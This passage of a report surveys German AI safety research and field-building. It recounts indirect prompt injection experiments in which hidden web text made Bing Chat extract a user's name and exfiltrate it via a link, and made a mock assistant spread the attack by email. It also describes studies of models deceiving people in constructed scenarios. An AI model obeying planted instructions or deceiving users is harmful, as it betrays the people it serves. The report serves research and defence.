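CISPA reports that it joined the Helmholtz Association in 2017 and is growing towards a target of 1,000 employees. It is also building a campus in nearby St. Ingbert with room for more than 1,600 people, some of them at start-ups (CISPA, 2026). AI now makes up a good part of its research. Of the 128 papers that CISPA counts at nine recent conferences, 53 were at the three big machine-learning conferences and the rest at conferences on security and cryptography. This split is only a rough guide, because many machine-learning papers have nothing to do with risk and some security papers are about AI.

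Computer security specialists tend to ask where a program takes in text from strangers and what that text could trigger. A properly written booking system stores whatever a customer types into the name field as a name, even if the customer types a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page it has just opened as one long text, and it has to infer from the wording which parts are instructions.

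The harm from such an attack depends more on what the model is connected to than on the model's own goals, which hardly matter here. A chatbot that can only talk can mislead its user, but one that can send emails or move money also gives an attacker a way into those systems. A model that follows instructions very reliably may even be easier to attack, because it also follows the attacker's.

### Instructions hidden in data

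Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can manipulate a chatbot without having access to it, by placing instructions on a web page, in an email or in the comments of a piece of software, as with the payment reference in the bank example. They called this indirect prompt injection. Until early 2023, most people who worried about prompt injection had pictured a user typing a cleverly worded prompt into the chatbot. Abdelnabi and Kai Greshake of Saarland University were joint lead authors, and Mario Fritz of CISPA was a co-author.

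They first built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so the tests could not affect anything outside them. After Microsoft released Bing Chat, a real product with many of the same abilities, they tested that too. They hid text in pages that only they opened, which Bing Chat could read through a browser sidebar.

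In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. It gave no script, so the model came up with the conversation itself. The tester played a journalist who only wanted to know about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about the user's plans for the day and job, and then asked whether the user wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" online community. The link's address contained the name in scrambled form, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker.

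After reading an email containing an attack, the mock assistant forwarded the attack to everyone in its address book, much as a computer worm spreads. In another test, it saved part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers restarted it, it behaved normally until someone asked it to look at the notes, which compromised it again. Bing Chat's filters didn't help much, because it ended conversations when a user typed in a known trick for getting round its rules but accepted such text from a web page.

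Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks but reported no success rates, so their study doesn't show how often the attacks would work. Some of the attacks worked poorly. Hidden text could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggests to programmers in small examples, but the effect was considerably weaker in larger programs. The underlying flaw doesn't depend on these details, because a model that receives instructions and data through the same channel can always confuse the two.

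That is still true of language models in 2026, and the defences mostly work around it. Developers can train a model to give instructions from a web page less weight than instructions from its user. They can also put a filter in front of the model, as in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025). Both make attacks harder, but an attacker can reword a message as often as necessary. Sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing, and about ten of them would get past a filter that stops 99 percent of attempts.

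It is probably more reliable to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do afterwards. The bank from the first section could let its chatbot read payment references but have the customer confirm every transfer on a phone. An attacker could still make the chatbot say odd things, but could empty the account only if the customer confirmed the transfer. Such limits make agents less convenient, and convenience is why people want them. Companies have been giving agents more tools and less supervision since 2023.

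### What image models remember

Large models can also do harm by reproducing private or copyrighted text and images from their training data. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA study how this happens and how to stop it. The European Research Council awarded Boenisch about €1.5 million over five years for research on privacy in large models (Theobald, 2025, *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*). Dziedzic has since won a grant of the same type.

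One line of their work, with researchers in Darmstadt, concerns image generators that memorise training images. A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. Different noise normally leads to different pictures, but for some descriptions the model produces the same image from its training data every time. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the model such images are stored. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 500 descriptions that other researchers had already linked to memorised images.

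They measured how active each of the model's neurons (its small computing units) usually is, then looked for neurons that reacted unusually strongly to a memorised description. They switched these off, starting with the most extreme, until the copying stopped. Then they switched them back on one by one to find out which mattered.

Surprisingly few neurons were responsible for the copying. The median for exact copies was four, and for each of 28 descriptions a single neuron was enough. Two neurons, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 percent of the exact copies. Switching off the responsible neurons reduced the typical similarity between the model's picture and the original from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. The quality of the model's other pictures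 hardly declined, even with 750 neurons off. A company could apparently prevent such copying by deleting a handful of neurons before publishing its model.

A year later, several of the same researchers showed that switching off neurons does not remove memorised images from a model. A model translates a description into numbers before it starts to draw. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) adjusted these numbers directly, in 50 small steps, to see whether any input would still bring the images back. Before any neurons were switched off, the model could reproduce 98 percent of the exactly memorised images. With the neurons off, the original descriptions brought back 20 percent, but the adjusted numbers brought back 99 percent. A rival method, which deletes individual connections, did better but also failed. The original descriptions then brought back 0 percent and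 the adjusted numbers 72 percent.

To check whether the numbers themselves had supplied the pictures, the researchers tried images the model had not memorised. None of these appeared after 50 steps, and forcing the model to copy an arbitrary picture took more than 500. The memorised images must therefore still have been in the model, and switching off neurons had only blocked the usual way of retrieving them.

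The search uses the original image as its target, so only someone who already has the image can recover it this way. The experiment proves that the deletion failed, but it doesn't give a thief a convenient method. The failure still matters to a photographer or a patient who wants an image removed from a published model. Kowalczuk and colleagues report that they could remove the images properly by repeatedly searching for inputs that still produce them and retraining the whole model against those inputs.

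The first study had tested its solution only with the descriptions everyone already knew about, and it worked on those. Safety testers can easily make the same mistake when they ask a model obvious dangerous questions and count the refusals. The numbers don't apply to that case, because removing one picture is a different task from removing a whole subject, as the researchers stress.

Image autoregressive models, a newer kind of image generator that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes, may leak more of their training data than diffusion models do. In *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave the largest model they studied the beginnings of images to complete, and recovered 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. They could also identify about 95 percent of training images while wrongly flagging only 1 percent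 of other images, compared with about 6 percent for diffusion models under comparable attacks. Autoregressive models are faster and produce images of similar quality, so a company that chooses one for its speed may unknowingly make its training data less private.

### Guarantees from DFKI and research in Darmstadt

While CISPA's researchers mostly show how AI systems fail, DFKI set up CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, to work on showing that they won't. It opened in Saarbrücken in September 2023. Its main goal, according to DFKI's *CERTAIN* (2023), is technology that guarantees an AI system does exactly what its designers intended. CERTAIN is a consortium with outside partners but legally belongs to DFKI. It also works on standards and certification. DFKI says that industry is actively calling for certification while the state of research is still "very inadequate".

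A guarantee covers only what someone has specified precisely. An engineer could prove that the bank's software never transfers more than €500 without the customer's confirmation, because that rule is precise and sits outside the language model. Nobody can prove that the chatbot never misunderstands a customer, because nobody has defined misunderstanding precisely. A certificate that covers only the transfer rule would therefore not much help the customer who asked to "clear out" an account.

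*The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, Koch, Paaßen and Herbert's account of a workshop in Bielefeld, reports a more general form of the same doubt. Some participants thought that rare or unforeseen situations, such as a hacking attack, will always fall outside a formal specification and leave some risk. That is a good reason not to rely on guarantees alone, but they can still be useful, because a proven limit on transfers would hold even after a successful prompt injection.

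In Darmstadt, Kristian Kersting, who is affiliated with the technical university, DFKI and the Hessian AI centre hessian.AI, co-wrote both studies on memorised images. The city also has a publicly funded cluster called "Reasonable AI", whose scope is broader than safety. According to *Best Paper Awards for hessian.AI Researchers*, the cluster has supported work including a benchmark for automated fact-checking. Patrick Schramowski of DFKI, Kersting, Boenisch, Dziedzic and others developed the design for a national institute presented in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*

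### Deception experiments in Stuttgart

Thilo Hagendorff, who leads the AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart, came to the subject from ethics. His group is part of the university's IRIS3D programme. The publications listed in his IRIS3D profile range from work on privacy, discrimination and ethics guidelines around 2019 to current work on AI deception and resistance to being shut down.

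Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, published in PNAS in 2024, asked whether language models can work out how to give someone a false belief. He wrote eight short scenarios by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training, had GPT-4 produce 120 versions of each, and presented every version with the two possible answers in both orders. That made 1,920 tasks for ten models. Half of the tasks tested whether a model understands that someone else holds a false belief, and the other half tested whether it would create one.

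In the simplest deception scenario, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains something valuable, and the model's task is to prevent the theft. In a variant, the model must label one of two boxes "extremely expensive item" before the burglar arrives. In a harder version, the burglar expects a trick. The model should then tell the truth, because the burglar will disbelieve it and go to the wrong room. Hagendorff also ran the two simple scenarios with an ordinary visitor instead of a burglar and no stated reason to lie, then repeated these tests after a prompt that encouraged the model to be ruthless.

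The table gives the percentage of answers that would have misled the other person. There were only two options, so guessing gives 50.

| Situation | ChatGPT, rooms | ChatGPT, labels | GPT-4, rooms | GPT-4, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar suspects nothing | 89.6 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Burglar expects a trick | 5.8 | 3.3 | 11.7 | 62.1 |
| Same, with a prompt to reason step by step | 3.3 | 3.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
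| Ordinary visitor | 9.2 | 35.8 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Same, after a ruthless prompt | 53.3 | 49.2 | 59.6 | 90.8 |

Older models such as GPT-2 did little better than guessing even on the simple tasks. ChatGPT did far worse than guessing when the burglar expected a trick, because it kept telling the simple lie, which a suspicious burglar sees through. GPT-4 often made the same mistake with the rooms until Hagendorff asked it to reason step by step.

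The last two rows are harder to interpret. Hagendorff sees a slight misalignment in the models' sometimes misleading a harmless visitor. Some of these answers may be mistakes, though, since a model that mixes up the boxes gets counted as deceptive. ChatGPT's results after the ruthless prompt are also close to chance. GPT-4's jump from 23 to 91 percent on the labels is too large to explain by chance.

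These results don't show that a model wants to deceive anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that the burglar prompts already specify who knows what and what the model is supposed to want, and describe a situation in which lying is the way to get it. A model that chooses the lie is solving a small logic puzzle. Most people would also want a model to mislead a burglar. ChatGPT tended to refuse the room task at first, saying it would not help with anything illegal, and Hagendorff had to work around the refusal to get an answer.

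Hagendorff concedes much of this. He says his study cannot show how inclined models are to deceive in general, and he makes no claims about what goes on inside them. He borrows his notion of deception from research on animals, where biologists describe a bird as deceiving a rival without settling what the bird intends. Philosophers may not accept this notion. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026), written at the University of Bochum, starts from the usual definition, under which a deceiver intentionally causes a belief that it knows or thinks is false. People disagree about whether a language model can know or intend anything.

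The results are still useful as evidence of ability. By the summer of 2023, one could no longer say that language models were too confused about other people's beliefs to mislead anyone systematically, as one could have in 2022. Nobody is sure why this changed so fast. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether bigger models, more memorised text or new training methods were responsible. The Tübingen study of false answers to harmful requests is stronger evidence that models will deceive without being asked, because the researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone.

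The group's second study on the subject, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), appeared in a machine-learning journal. IRIS3D (2026) announced on 2 February that two American philanthropic organisations, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences, would fund research on deceptive behaviour in AI agents and on detecting test awareness in reasoning models. The announcement does not include the amounts. The Tübingen groups' British grant also funds research on test awareness. Baden-Württemberg's science ministry had supported the 2023 experiments, so funding for this kind of work in Stuttgart has shifted from the state to foreign donors.

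The new grants could help with the main weakness of the old experiments, because researchers can use agents that carry out long tasks with real tools to test whether a model misleads people when no prompt suggests it. Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders, appears to want this too. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* warns that stylised scenarios can mislead if they don't resemble real use, and the earlier scenario with two rooms and a burglar is highly stylised.

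### What the researchers disagree about

The Bielefeld workshop brought together computer scientists, philosophers, neuroscientists, mathematicians and social scientists at the university's Centre for Interdisciplinary Research. Koch works in Paris, so the disagreements Koch and colleagues recorded are not purely German, but they apply fairly well to the German groups. The participants all wanted AI systems to be safe but disagreed about which risks are likely and which methods would help. Koch and colleagues trace much of this to a more basic disagreement among researchers about what today's systems can do.

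People who think AI is overestimated worry that a hospital or an employer will hand decisions to a system that isn't good enough, while those who think it is underestimated worry about what a capable system could do in the wrong hands or on its own. The same result can support both worries. For example, in the Tübingen test of agents that train other models, the best agent improved the models a lot but stayed far behind the companies. Further tests can narrow this disagreement, at least for current models. They help less with catastrophic risks, which are hard to estimate because they have never materialised.

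The participants agreed that most risks depend on how people use a system as well as on the technology. One of their examples was an isolated person who becomes dependent on an AI companion, adopts extreme views and eventually does something catastrophic. They also agreed that how dangerous an AI system is depends little on whether it is conscious. Koch and colleagues see signs of agreement that building ever larger models is inadvisable for now, and that smaller models for well-defined purposes may be better.

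The advice to build small models with a clear purpose deserves some suspicion, since it suits the people who gave it. A German university can afford to build such models, and a centre like CERTAIN has some hope of certifying them. The advice may still be right, but it offers little protection from the large models that companies elsewhere build anyway.

Judging by institutions' stated aims, most research outside Tübingen concerns reliability, privacy, fairness and security, and relatively little concerns the particular dangers of frontier models. New funding often goes to the same topics. In August 2026 the University of Bayreuth (2026) opened an AI Responsibility Centre, funded by the Bavarian science ministry, where specialists in information systems, law and philosophy will study human oversight, explainable AI, fairness and how to apply the AI Act. Among the groups described here, Hagendorff's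 is the clearest exception to this pattern.

Greshake and Hagendorff both used GPT-4, which was about as capable as anything on the market in 2023, because OpenAI let anyone with an account use it. The research on memorised images had to use older or smaller models, because researchers can't show that a model has copied something unless they know what it was trained on. Kowalczuk and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it was the only image generator with a large public list of memorised descriptions. The autoregressive image models had at most 2.1 billion parameters and were trained on a well-known public collection of images. University researchers can test how a frontier model behaves by paying for an account, but they can't check what it has memorised unless the company discloses the training data.

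## AI Safety Berlin and community building across Germany

The researchers in Tübingen, Saarbrücken and Stuttgart mostly reached their subject through academic careers. Outside the universities, a small number of organisers, many of them volunteers, try to recruit people who would otherwise never hear of AI safety, or would hear of it but take an ordinary engineering job. They call this work field-building, and it consists of courses, events, career advice and a little funding. They generally use the term "AI safety" in its narrow sense.

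### AI Safety Berlin

AI Safety Berlin is a network of people in the city who work, or would like to work, on AI safety research, policy or field-building. Gergő (2025) announced its launch that February in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard*, a newsletter of the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). The organisers had no funding and worked in a personal capacity. They were open to funding but not yet seeking it. The regular hosts include Manuel Allgaier and Trevor Lohrbeer.

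The network's main regular event is a coworking day with lunch. Desks are free from 10 a.m. At 1 p.m. people introduce themselves and pitch their work, then buy their own lunch for about €10. A talk or workshop usually follows at 2 p.m. The hosts invited Ben Balde of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, to one of these days. According to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, more than 100 British lawmakers supported the campaign, which was expanding to Germany.

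That lunch had 32 names on its guest list, while AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Techspace* lists 15 for a lunch in Kreuzberg. These figures probably count online sign-ups, so fewer people may have attended.

The organisers now rent desks at the Cambridge Innovation Center (CIC), a shared-office building, next to the Berlin node of the Foresight Institute. Visitors pay nothing. According to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch + Coworking @ Machwerk*, the network itself paid for the desks at an earlier venue, so it or its organisers must have found some money since the launch.

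AI Safety Berlin has worked with partners on bigger events. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit that runs courses on AI safety, helped it put on a day of very short talks and small discussion groups, with an afternoon that participants planned themselves. BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures Forum* lists 76 guests. AI Safety Berlin held a larger event at the Hertie School, a public policy university, with a student group, the Hertie AI Policy Initiative. Two people who co-wrote Europe 2031, a scenario in which Europe loses its economic and political weight, came to answer questions and host discussion tables. AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right* lists 206 guests.

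An evening event on Europe's future attracted more than six times as many people as the ControlAI lunch. Many Berliners are apparently interested in AI policy but don't want to spend a working day with safety researchers, although evening events are also easier to attend.

### The Foresight node next door

The Foresight Institute is an American non-profit that has promoted ambitious technologies since 1986. It opened its Berlin node on 1 April 2026, the same day as its San Francisco node. Projects can apply for office space, grants (typically $30,000 to $100,000) and access to private computing clusters. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives two reasons for the programme: AI might develop abilities that could destroy civilisation, and a few organisations might end up with most of the computing power, talent and decision-making. Besides AI safety, the 2026 call for proposals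 invited work on nanotechnology, whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer) and biostasis (preserving people in the hope of reviving them later).

In *A Node Manager's Diary*, the node's manager, Royes, reports that its residents have lunch with AI Safety Berlin every second week. In June 2026 he expected the network to have nine resident desks soon. As one example of the space's usefulness, he describes a lunch when two young researchers from Ocean Protocol stopped by. By the end of it, people were exploring whether the node could host one of the visitors' brain-imaging rigs, though this had little to do with AI safety.

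### Safe AI Germany and the local groups

Germany had several local AI safety groups before 2026 but no national organisation to support them. Jessica Pu Wang, a mathematician who had helped organise the FrontierMath benchmark at the research group Epoch AI, started Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026 and at first funded it herself.

Her case rests on the number of graduates. In Germany, 35 percent of master's degrees are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with an EU average of 25 percent. Virtually none of the best graduates go into AI safety, which SAIGE attributes to a lack of context and infrastructure. A simpler explanation is that mechanical engineering alone employs 1.3 million people in Germany, while AI safety employs very few. A national organisation can tell graduates about the field much more easily than it can create jobs in it.

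SAIGE was self-funded only briefly. Wang's account on the crowdfunding site Manifund shows about $89,000 in donations in early 2026, including a single payment of $80,000. Another $30,000 followed for a conference. The Foresight Institute also awarded Wang a fellowship, and its *Jessica Pu Wang* (2026) mentions a plan for a residential programme in Berlin. After about six months, SAIGE had a second full-time employee.

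Nearly 300 people registered for SAIGE's online launch in March, and its *Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026) lists 85 guests at its first in-person event, held at the Foresight node in April. SAIGE also runs a "Pivot Track" for professionals who want to change careers, which received 43 applications before the launch. The conference, a European Frontier AI Safety Day, was planned for 5 September in Berlin with Foresight as co-host. SAIGE's *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* projected about 230 guests, talks by researchers and policy experts, and a closing panel on European AI security institutes.

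The local groups are older and mostly depend on students and other volunteers. Aachen, Saarland and Tübingen have groups, and students in Tübingen can also take the university's own safety course. AI Safety Saarland attracted more than 300 people to a talk with Anthropic, and its founder, Manon Kempermann, went on to lead SAIGE's incubator programme. The founder of the Aachen group has received grants from Open Philanthropy and from Kairos, an organisation that supports student groups. By March 2026, SAIGE was helping people set up new groups in Frankfurt, Bonn and Nuremberg.

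### From an introductory course to a job

Field-builders see entry into AI safety as a series of steps. A newcomer takes an introductory course, tries a small project, works on a larger one with a mentor, and applies for a fellowship or a job. People drop out at every step, and field-builders hope that those who remain are able and committed.

AI Safety Collab, an ENAIS project, provides the first step. A central team handles applications, scheduling and technical infrastructure, while local groups look after their own communities. The winter 2026 course had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. According to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, the discussion leaders worked for free because there was no money to pay them.

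Two earlier rounds in Germany offer a rare look at how many people get through. AIS Collab Germany published these figures:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Came at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished the course | 30 | 38 |
| Submitted a project | fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Answered the feedback survey | about 18 | about 8 |

Of 201 applicants, 68 finished the course and at most six, or about 3 percent of applicants, submitted a project. The organisers estimate that the course took nine to ten hours of work per person who finished, or at least 100 hours per project. Counting by project is harsh because the project was optional. The organisers have since suggested making it compulsory and offering a small prize.

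The organisers also report that around a quarter of participants planned to pursue a career in AI safety. In the summer survey, a quarter of the respondents would have been two people. Respondents were probably more enthusiastic than people who had stopped coming, and the organisers call the results indicative. Half of the winter respondents and a quarter of the summer ones said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. These answers are better evidence that the course introduces people to AI safety than that it leads to jobs in the field.

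The course has since grown a lot and become much less German. In spring 2025 it had 234 participants, of whom 32 were in London and 12 in Berlin. *Better Futures Fellowship*, which advertises a newer course on how to make the long-term future go well, reports 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over eleven rounds. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (Lili and Dennis, 2025) gives a completion rate of 54 percent. In the two German rounds, 55 percent of those who came at least once finished, so growth doesn't seem to have changed the dropout rate much.

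SAIGE's incubator covers the next two steps. *Incubator (Spring 2026)* describes a two-week introduction, which people with previous knowledge can skip, followed by a mentored project that takes about eight hours a week until July. SAIGE received 69 mentor applications and accepted 22 because it couldn't manage more.

SAIGE defines success for people who finish the programme fairly generously. It counts permanent jobs, short contracts, fellowships such as MATS and founding an organisation, but also unpaid work such as advising policymakers or giving educational talks. An engineer who finishes the programme, goes back to the same job and gives a few talks on AI risk would therefore count. In its funding bid, SAIGE acknowledges that participants might not be good enough for the major safety organisations and might go back to standard technology jobs, in which case it would have wasted the money.

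There is better data on the more advanced courses abroad, though it is still inconclusive. ARENA, a programme in Britain that teaches the technical skills of safety research, asked participants to rate themselves before and after. ARENA reports that in its sixth round, average confidence rose from 4.2 to 7.0 out of 10 in testing language models, and from 3.7 to 6.1 in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Some participants thought the ratings understated their improvement, because they had also discovered how much they didn't know.

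Even a long list of graduates with good jobs would prove little about a course's effect. ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places in its seventh round, and anyone it picks from such a field has a decent chance of finding a research job without it. A fairer test would compare people who only just got in with people who only just missed out, or admit borderline applicants by lottery. A course like ARENA could do this, but AI Safety Collab could not have in the summer of 2024, when it accepted 82 of its 83 applicants. There is reasonable evidence that these courses find interested people and teach them something, but hardly any that they produce researchers who would not have become researchers anyway.

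### Research on donations, and protest

COAI Research, a small non-profit company in Nuremberg, hopes to hire. Its researchers work on interpretability, on detecting when AI agents hide what they can do, and on how people keep their own judgement when they work with AI. COAI Research's *Help keep humanity in charge of AI development* sets a 2026 funding target of €90,000 for each of two doctoral posts and €30,000 for running costs. Anyone who gives at least €10,000 a year may be invited to join a circle of supporters who hear more about the research.

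COAI has published a series of short notes, including an analysis of how exposed German jobs are to AI, and COAI Research's *Human-Compatible AI* announces a free two-day conference on transparency. COAI wants to be one of the EU's leading institutes for human-compatible AI. This will be difficult on its budget, since its full target of €210,000 is about 1 percent of what the Tübingen AI Center receives every year.

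PauseAI Germany suits people who would rather campaign than do research. It belongs to an international movement. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development* that the movement's supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Germany, in May 2024. PauseAI Germany has been listed in the Bundestag's public register of interest groups since January 2026, as a citizens' movement with an address in Halle. Its main demand in Lobbyregister's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) is a ban under international law on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly approved. PauseAI also wants an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to license the training of powerful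 models, and it wants independent safety tests before anyone deploys them.

PauseAI is still getting organised in Berlin. Its second meeting there, in May 2026, covered how to win the attention of the public and policymakers and which groups might become partners. PauseAI asked for no previous experience, which makes joining far easier than getting through a course and an incubator.

### Effective altruism

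Many of the organisers know each other through effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many EA members concluded years ago that AI could cause a global catastrophe, so EA groups became a natural place to recruit.

Links between AI safety groups in Germany and effective altruism (EA) are easy to find. Between 2019 and 2022, Allgaier received grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, for EA Berlin, EA Germany and a Berlin conference, though he is no longer affiliated with EA Germany. AI Safety Berlin held a hackathon in an office used by Effektiv Spenden, an EA charity, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*. SAIGE's advisers include the directors of EA UK and EA Switzerland. An EA opportunities board lists SAIGE's incubator under "Building effective altruism",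 but AI generated the listing's text, so SAIGE may not have chosen the label.

EA provides rooms, contacts and experienced advisers, but it also puts some people off. Gergő says that people who care about AI safety but not about EA often think EA conferences aren't for them. AIS Collab Germany recommended recruiting outside EA networks, in subjects such as computer science and political science. Some field-builders also want the two communities to be more separate for EA's sake, since a group that talks mostly about AI may lose members who came to fight poverty. However, separate conferences and offices would cost more.

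Gergő answers that people don't have to be interested in EA to attend. Much of the programme is about AI safety, and he goes only to meet other people in the field. Similarly, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Berlin invited both EA Berlin's members and "everyone interested in making AI go well" to their forum.

Apart from who may attend, a field can also be narrow because of who hears about its events and what the organisers think the subject is. SAIGE warns in its funding bid that German engineers may mistake AI safety for "boring compliance work or standard cybersecurity", because they associate *Sicherheit* with technical inspections and data protection. It proposes to start with reliability engineering and formal verification, then steer people towards the risks of very advanced AI. But researchers at CISPA, who work on security, and at DFKI's CERTAIN centre, who work on formal guarantees,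 might object to their fields being treated mainly as a way to get engineers' attention. A broader community would probably need to treat some of the problems they work on as AI safety in their own right.

### One European centre or many small ones

The organisers also have to decide how much to run centrally. London is the only large hub for AI safety in Europe, and people from the EU now find it harder to work there. A single well-funded European body could pay for new groups, collect teaching materials and give outsiders a single point of contact. EA already has a similar body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which has the money to start groups where it thinks they will do the most good.

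Supporters of a distributed approach would start with local groups. They argue that people stick with a subject when they regularly meet others nearby who speak their language. Local groups also test the approach on a small scale. If nobody turns up in one city, the organisers have lost a few evenings, and they can change the plan before anyone builds an institution around it. Successful groups can then form a national organisation that knows the country's politics and universities, and national organisations can eventually build a European network together. Most supporters of this approach do want a European body in the end, but they expect it to work better if it grows out of existing organisations.

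The strongest case for doing some things centrally comes from local groups. In comments on SAIGE's funding bid, one local organiser wrote that there is often a gap between running a reading group and changing someone's career, because volunteers don't know the right people. A community builder in Berlin wrote that a German AI safety day is hard to organise without an organisation behind it. Both commenters supported the bid, so their enthusiasm is to be expected, but the problems they describe are specific and plausible.

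SAIGE went national before most German cities had a group, although it took its incubator from the Saarland group. This was quick, but it made the project depend heavily on Wang. The first risk she lists is that she burns out and the project stalls. A network of local groups would more easily survive losing one organiser, but volunteers graduate and move away, so SAIGE wanted something more stable than student initiatives.

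European organisers combine central coordination with local work. AI Safety Collab handles the paperwork centrally and leaves recruiting to local groups, and in 2025 field-builders from different countries held a 25-minute joint call each month. Ideas also spread without central coordination. A 2025 AI safety day in Zurich attracted more than 200 people, and *Save the Date* (2026) reports that organisers elsewhere in Europe are copying the format. SAIGE's plan for its September conference in Berlin looks fairly similar.

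## KIRA, a Berlin think tank on AI policy

While SAIGE and AI Safety Berlin look for people who might work on AI safety, the Berlin think tank KIRA tries to persuade AI safety policymakers. KIRA is short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (centre for AI risks and impacts). Daniel Privitera founded it in 2023 and still runs it. Its other registered lobbyists are Anton Leicht, who worked for a member of the Bundestag until the end of 2022, and Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy. Fox is now KIRA's European AI policy lead and advises European governments, according to *Dr Philip Fox*, AIDAQ's speaker page for a Berlin event.

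KIRA's staff have also worked on documents that other organisations publish, including the International AI Safety Report. Privitera was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

### Money and staff

KIRA is a non-profit company funded mainly by donations. It reported the figures below to the Bundestag's lobby register, in *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) and the December 2025 and June 2026 versions of the same entry. The register gives amounts as ranges and names only donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total.

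| | 2023 (from March) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | €70,001–80,000 | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Lobbying staff (full-time equivalents) | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,001–20,000 | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
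| Other named donors | none | Joel Richard, €40,001–50,000 | Mercator Stiftung, €10,001–20,000 |

KIRA reported no public grants above €10,000 in any of these years, so it doesn't depend on the government it lobbies. It relies heavily on the GTR Foundation, which gave between 61 and 71 percent of the donations KIRA received in 2025. Lobbying has also become a bigger part of KIRA's work, and its costs equaled about a third of donations in 2024 and about two thirds in 2025.

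The staff figures are less reliable. Two full-time posts for ten months can't have cost €30,000 or less, even at the minimum wage, so in 2023 the founders probably worked partly unpaid or KIRA counted their time generously.

These records don't measure KIRA's influence. The register lists the ministries that received its papers, but not whether anyone there read them or changed a draft as a result. It also omits some of the most promising routes to influence, such as Privitera's role in the code of practice, which isn't lobbying. The figures do show that KIRA is tiny. In 2025 it received less in donations than even COAI Research in Nuremberg hopes to raise in a year.

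### Duties for the companies that build models

KIRA's first position was on the AI Act. It wanted binding rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, including transparency and evaluation requirements. It wanted the companies that provide the models, not only those that use them, to be responsible for complying. The provisional deal of December 2023 contained such requirements, and KIRA then urged the German government to approve it in the Council.

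The case for putting the duties on providers is fairly strong. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can test whether the chatbot handles transfers properly, but it can't find out what the model learned in training or retrain it if something is wrong. It's also wasteful for 500 companies that build on the same model to each look for the same dangerous abilities when the provider could do it once.

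However, the value of a duty to evaluate depends on the quality of the evaluations. The Tübingen research on test awareness suggests that a provider could run every required test honestly and still get a misleading result. The work on the code of practice was therefore at least as important as the duty itself, because someone had to decide what counts as an adequate test.

KIRA got most of what it asked for, but it's hard to say how much it contributed, because much larger organisations wanted similar rules. KIRA also joined the lobby register only on 2 January 2024, more than three weeks after the deal, so its entries show little of what it did during the negotiations.

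### The case for a national institute

By autumn 2024, KIRA had turned to the German state's own knowledge of AI. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, Privitera and Leicht (2024) criticised Germany for showing far too little determination while other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities and hiring top technical people. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht (2025) proposed a non-regulatory AI Security Institute in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*. It would spot new developments in AI early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-related threats to national security.

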